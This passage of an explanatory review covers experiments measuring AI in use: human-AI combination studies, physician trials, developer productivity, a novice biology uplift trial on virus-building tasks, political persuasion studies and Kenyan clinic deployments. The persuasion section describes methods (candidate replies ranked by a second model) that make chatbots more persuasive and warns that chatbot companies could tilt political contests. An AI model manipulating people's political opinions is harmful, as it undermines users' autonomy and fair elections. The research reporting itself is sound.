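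They propose dividing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, into separate modules. The developer would supply the module on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and whoever builds the model into a product would supply the module on hazards, human oversight and backup controls in that setting. For a ship that plans its voyages with a general-purpose model, the developer would report the errors the model tends to make, and the ship's engineers would work out which of those errors could run the ship aground.

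## Experiments with people using AI

To find out how often people catch a model's mistakes, researchers have to watch people use it. In the standard experiment, they randomly assign some participants to work with AI and leave the rest with their usual tools, such as a search engine. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, and would then do better even without it. The experiment measures *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with their usual tools.

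The most informative experiments also give the same tasks to the model alone. If doctors get 60 per cent of cases right without AI and 75 per cent with it, the AI has helped them. But if the model gets 85 per cent right by itself, the doctors are also rejecting some of its correct answers. A hospital that had seen only the model's score would overestimate how well doctors do with it.

### When people and AI do better together

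Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To put accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale, they converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. For the second figure, the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.07 to 0.39 worse.

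The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team ran the same design on several tasks, with the same interface and the same pool of participants. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task, so testing it alone would not have shown any difference between them. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

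Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation shows how poor judgement reduced accuracy on the hotel reviews. If people and the AI made their errors independently, they would disagree about 48 per cent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about seven out of ten of those disagreements. A combined score of 69 per cent implies that participants picked the right side only about six times in ten. On balance, overruling the AI made the results worse.

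In over 95 per cent of the combinations behind these averages, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and on these tasks the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In the few tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the combinations gained 0.19 over the better of the two, although that gain could be due to chance.

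Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI and found much the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Most research on working with AI therefore cannot show whether people improved on the AI's work or made it worse.

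AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the newer review, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong. The review also excludes preprints, and because peer review is slow, it probably includes few experiments with the newest models. The results vary widely, and almost all of that variation reflects real differences between experiments, so the average of 0.53 is a weak basis for predicting results in a particular office or clinic.

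Both reviews support the weak form of the claim, since adding a person to an AI changes the result by an amount that cannot be determined from the AI's own score. They provide less support for the strong form. In the newer review, the best predictor of whether AI helped people was whether it outperformed them, which a test without users can help establish. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains where people and AI divided the work or where the AI explained its answers, but they treat these findings as leads for future experiments because the studies differed in many other ways. The earlier review found no clear effect from explanations.

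### Physicians given right and wrong advice

An average gain can hide two opposite effects, because good advice corrects some mistakes and bad advice causes others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, answers a question and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw the tool's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers did not warn them in the invitation that some of the tool's answers were wrong.

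Accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent over the 736 decisions. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

| | Decisions | What the physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, tool right | 171 | Switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) |
| Physician right at first, tool wrong | 48 | Gave up the right answer in 17 (35%) |

Good advice therefore worked about two times in three, and bad advice did damage about one time in three. The net effect depends on these rates and on how often each situation arises:

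**Change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the tool is right × how often physicians switch) − (share where only the physician is right × how often they give way)**

By the study's figures, this is a gain of 14.9 points and a loss of 2.3. Six other changes for the worse reduce the net gain to 11.8 points. A better model would increase the first share and reduce the second, while training the physicians or redesigning the screen might change how often they switch or give way.

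Physicians were much more likely to follow the tool's advice when they thought a citation supported it. When the tool was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer in 77 per cent of cases if they thought a citation supported it and in 34 per cent if they thought none did. When the tool was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. Developers add citations so that people can check an answer, but here a passage on the right disease or drug seems to have reassured physicians even though it did not establish the answer.

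That finding rests on a few dozen decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked convincing. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been the more plausible ones. They also did not randomise anyone to work without the tool. Every physician answered first alone and then with the tool, so some of the 11.8 points may come from thinking about the question twice.

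The physicians with the tool did no better than the tool alone, which correctly answered about 86 per cent of the pool of questions from which the researchers drew theirs. The tool used Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers chose partly because a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep patient data on site. With GPT-5 instead, the tool made roughly half as many errors on the full question set. The institution's need for privacy thus limited which model the physicians could use, which affected how often they saw wrong answers.

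A second study, unlike the first, was randomised, and it used harder material. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. A 2026 revision added an experiment in which 101 physicians from across the United States each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had already rated how much good or harm the possible actions in each case would do, and an automated grader compared every plan with those ratings.

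Physicians scored higher with AI available than without it, but below leading models working alone. Many made little use of the AI. Those who did consult GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case and often left its sound suggestions out of their plans. Their plans combined with all of GPT-5.4's recommendations would have scored higher than either did alone, so the physicians knew things that the model had missed.

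The scores may overstate the shortfall. The grader often counted an action as missing when a physician had implied it without writing it down, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may not think to write down. Wu and colleagues analysed good advice that physicians ignored rather than bad advice that they accepted, so this experiment cannot confirm the one-in-three rate from dermatology. Both studies used written cases, so trials in working clinics, such as those in Kenya, are also needed.

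The choice of model also made a considerable difference. On the benchmark, the share of cases in which a model's advice could have led to severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, depending on the model, and most of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

### Software developers who misjudged their speed

A trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly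 assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. But tasks took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. A company that relied on a survey of these programmers would therefore have wrongly concluded that AI was saving them time.

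The trial covered a small group of programmers in a situation that left AI little room to help. They knew their projects extremely well, and much of what they knew about how the code should look was not written down where a model could read it. The result does not apply to beginners or to experienced people working on unfamiliar code. The trial also tested tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date.

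METR began a larger trial later that year and described the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Among programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4 per cent less (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they offered.

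By then many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for half their tasks, so some declined to join. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, leaving them out would make it look less useful than it is. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any single task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

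Experiments that compare people working with and without AI generally become harder to run as people find AI more useful, because fewer will agree to join a comparison group that works without it. Firm-level data on coding avoid this difficulty, but the lack of random assignment creates other problems.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The main worry about AI and biological weapons is that AI might let people with no training do what only experts could do before. Models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, sometimes better than specialists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

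Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

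The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). Growing cells was the only task on which AI may have helped noticeably. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without AI, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI also tended to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step.

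The main comparison could detect little because there were only nine full successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. Using this model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85 per cent.

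The conversation logs partly explain why models with strong test scores helped participants so little. Participants readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. To assemble DNA, they needed the models to analyse sequences and name the right fragments and chemicals, and the models often got these wrong. Beginners had no way to spot these errors, though an expert might have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

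The trial is good evidence that scores on biology tests overstated what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025. It does not show that newer models give no uplift, and it could not rule out a worthwhile benefit even from the models it tested. One obstacle was the models' errors with sequences and materials, which developers can reduce. Hong and colleagues point to newer tools, trained specifically on biology, that make fewer such errors. They also expect people to get better at using AI for help, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

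Other parts of the design could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the job into separate exercises, whereas someone acting alone would have to obtain equipment and connect the steps. But participants had only four hours' instruction in using AI and could not study outside the sessions. The trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who could spot a wrong sequence and ask for another.

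### Persuasion and the problem of getting an audience

In the biology trial, people had to turn advice into skilled manual work. A chatbot trying to change someone's opinion only needs that person to read its messages, so we might expect its capability to matter more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had no such conversation.

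Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

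The researchers also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained openly available models on 9,000 successful conversations, which made no clear difference. In the second, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues class both methods as post-training, but the second leaves the persuading model unchanged and adds software around it. With that software, a small model that can run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Anyone who tested the small model without the software would have underestimated how persuasive it could be.

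Until recently it was unclear whether AI could be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first appeared June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with five groups of human persuaders in live text conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
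|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues; 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

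AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, by between 4.1 and 8.2 points. No individual persuader was reliably better than the AI, even though some were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

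The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half and wrote 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval of less than two points either way. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

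This supports the weak form of the claim, because the researchers removed the advantage by changing two settings, without any retraining. A messaging service that limited the length and speed of automated replies might have the same effect, though no one has tested that outside an experiment. But the ability to produce dozens of relevant claims in seconds comes from the model, and coaching did not enable people to match it. The accuracy of the claims mattered little. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, so responsibility for accuracy falls mainly on whoever trains, instructs and supervises the AI.

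The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Participants in these experiments were all paid to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people willing to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of finding them in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their experiments with over 10,000 people, chatbots based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations,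 at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, as their experiments suggested, each persuaded voter costs $74. Paying people to take part lowered this to between $48 and $53.

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes the chatbot look cheaper, but the comparison depends heavily on how much they discounted the advertisements' effect. People watch a video more attentively in an experiment than in real life, so the researchers asked 12 specialists how much of its effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1 per cent, and does not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that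 their assumptions favour the chatbot, and the safer conclusion is that nobody yet knows which is cheaper.

Getting people to talk to the chatbot is a firmer constraint. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than one in a hundred. On those figures, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would change about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election, but half the country's adults would have to see the advertisement. More persuasive models would change more minds per conversation, but they wouldn't make anyone more willing to start one.

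That limit applies to campaigns that have to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the companies that run those chatbots don't have to pay for an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could give one side an advantage in a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

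## Trials and audits in working clinics

The physicians in the dermatology and NOHARM studies worked on written cases, without a queue of patients or a slow computer. One of the best-documented examples of how such working conditions affect the use of a model comes from Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a year of supervised practice. They treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior doctor to ask.

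*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes for mistakes. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, a clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose which part of the visit to ask about. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen responses. They gave 85 of them four or five marks out of five, rated 14 as neutral, found none harmful, and could not judge one because the visit had too few notes. This audit was close to a capability evaluation, and the tool looked ready. But clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often did not act on correct advice.

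Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run automatically. Whenever a clinician moved to the next part of the record, the software sent the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant moderate concerns, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert meant a safety-critical problem. The clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing, but could still keep the original decision.

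The model also changed between the two versions, because the first went into use before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the new design. The second version provides better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), it ran on the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, and Penda made many changes to the system around that model in the first few months.

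### Changing the deployment around GPT-4o

Penda made some of the changes before launch. It first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, the check also raised a red alert for every gap in a patient's history. It was reasonable to ask for the missing details, but recording them all would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians had time to write, so the team raised the threshold for a red alert.

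On 30 January 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. An induction period in February exposed problems that testing had missed. The tool recommended diagnostic tests that the clinics could not run, and it flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Staff who sat in on consultations also noticed that feedback often arrived too late, because responses slowed as more clinicians used the tool at once. Penda rewrote the instructions to the model to cut the unhelpful alerts, and re-engineered the software until the average response took under three seconds.

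Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on the alerts using a measure called "left in red", the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red when the tool last checked it. Fixing the problem normally turned the alert yellow or green. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who could not see its alerts, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received. In the first month, the clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so poor advice was not the main reason for the small difference.

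A model's correct advice can help a patient only if someone sees it. During the induction period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. A test of the model would have marked this advice as correct, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw it, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

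In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told each clinician what share of their visits stayed in red and how they ranked against their peers. Many were surprised by their ranking. Some also had to finish their notes earlier, because they had been completing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine.

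| | Induction period | Main period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, clinicians without it | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in history-taking errors | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |

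The fall in visits left in red is the clearest evidence here that deployment matters, because the model stayed the same and the comparison group's results barely changed. Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from it, as the share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent. In the comparison group, that share stayed between 45 and 50 per cent.

The effect on errors is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for both diagnosis and treatment, and a rough calculation from them suggests that chance could explain either improvement. Penda also fixed the software, adjusted the alerts and coached its staff, all within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Coaching did not reach everyone, and by the end the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red were getting worse.

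### Fewer errors in the notes

The main results come from 108 physicians who rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7 to 24 per cent) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (interval 7 to 18 per cent). The raters still judged the treatment wrong or inadequate in roughly 49 per cent of visits with the tool, compared with 57 per cent without it. It is hard to conclude from this, as OpenAI does, that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor", because the study did not test a better model.

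The raters could see only what clinicians had written. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This is most likely for history-taking, where a question that the clinician asked but did not write down would count as an error. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

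Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek more treatment elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine.

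OpenAI paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda, both of which stood to gain from a good result. Random allocation and blinded ratings provide some protection against bias, but an independent trial was still needed. The published total of 39,849 visits also differs slightly from the paper's table, which lists 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, or 39,579 in all. OpenAI's web page gives the first number as 20,859, which would produce the published total.

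### The trial with patient outcomes

The independent trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which now used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and enrolled about 9,700 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

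The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2 per cent) and for 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0 per cent).

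Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but the adjusted estimate favours using it. Because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, the two groups' patients were split unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Failure rates may differ between clinics for reasons unrelated to AI. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, or about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The interval ran from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase, so the tool may have had no effect.

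The notes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But there was little sign of improvement in the care of particular conditions. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed real gains. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that patients get better treatment when the written plan improves.

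An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so conditions were more ordinary than during Penda's coaching campaign.

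### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 to 1 per cent. A standard rule of thumb shows how quickly the number of patients grows when the expected benefit is smaller:

**Patients needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) × 1.5 ÷ d²**

Here *p* is the failure rate without the tool and *d* is the difference to be detected. The factor of 16 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and the trial included the factor of 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Under this rule, detecting a fall from 2 to 1 per cent requires about 9,400 patients in all, close to the 9,000 the researchers aimed for.

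A halving of treatment failures was a lot to expect. If every failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13 per cent of failures, in line with the reduction in errors in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0 to 1.74 per cent. The rule then gives about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, also said a trial would need that many, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

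Many failures have causes that no advice to a clinician could remove. Patients may not take their medicine, or may have an illness that gets worse despite good care. Many others recover whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. For example, a patient given the wrong prescription for a cold will probably still be well in a fortnight.

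Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If a child like this had been sent home undiagnosed during the trial, the missed defect would have counted as a treatment failure only if someone had discovered it within 14 days.

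The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned. Some clinicians without the tool may have used it until a few days earlier and kept habits they learned from it. Penda already supervised its care closely. An older system of simple computerised reminders, introduced alongside other improvements, had raised its adherence to national guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent within a year. A clinic with lower standards might therefore have more to gain from the tool.

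These explanations show only that the trial's result is compatible with a modest benefit, which would still be worth having at about four US cents a patient. The tool probably changed what clinicians wrote and decided, but nobody has yet shown that it made patients healthier.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

The Kenyan studies show how users and procedures can waste good advice, but a study of English patient records found more fault with the advice itself. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, could find unsafe prescriptions in patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician then checked the model's work on 277 patients. The patients were real, but no one treated them on the model's advice,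 so the study evaluated only the model's capability.

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not. But it identified exactly the right problems in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct remedy in only 71 of those 121. Its answer was entirely correct for just 47 per cent of the 277 patients. A buyer who tested only whether the model could detect unsafe prescribing would have missed most of these errors.

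Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them by cause. Only 14 per cent were factual errors, such as a wrong belief about what a brand of heart medicine contained. The rest came from applying medical knowledge badly to the patient or the health service. The model recommended restarting all the heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier, although the priority for someone in her condition may be comfort. It also advised stopping amitriptyline at once in a patient who needed to reduce the dose gradually.

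Missing context explains only part of the model's errors. One patient took two strengths of ramipril, a blood-pressure medicine, because no single tablet contained the intended dose. The model treated this as an accidental duplicate, even though the researchers had told it that doctors commonly combine tablets in this way. The choice of model also mattered. With the same records and instructions, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.46 on an automated score from 0 to 1, a smaller model from the same family averaged 0.33, and Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, averaged 0.24.

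Other failures may reflect how the study was set up. The records contained no free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained a decision, and the instructions pushed the model towards definite action when it might have done better to ask for more information. Only one clinician marked the answers, and saw the model's output before judging the cases, which probably made agreement more likely. Most of the mistakes would have caused little or no harm even if someone had acted on them without checking, though about 8 per cent could have caused moderate or severe harm. The study did not test whether a pharmacist would catch many of these mistakes or be reassured by a tool that is so good at noticing that something is wrong.

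### A sepsis alarm that did not travel well

Hospitals had a similar problem before chatbots existed. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's predictions against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

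Epic had reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model would have raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Staff would have had to investigate about eight patients with alarms to find one with sepsis.

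Epic later changed the model's definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to the health news outlet STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, 2022). Local training changes the model, but differently for each hospital, so this remedy combines both sides of the argument about where safety belongs.

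*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at Michigan, found that the Epic model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Part of the higher score probably came from data that doctors generate once they suspect sepsis, such as orders for tests, and a warning that depends on those data is of little use to a doctor who already suspects it.

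### Mammograms and a redesigned workflow

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening had a better result. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore tested a new division of labour as well as a new tool, which few of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews did.

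*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial led by Lund University. Among nearly 106,000 women, screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with about the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI, according to the university's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

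The researchers set out to show that the new workflow was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and they succeeded. They did not establish that it reduces interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Many headlines focused on this 12 per cent fall, but the confidence interval ran from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise.

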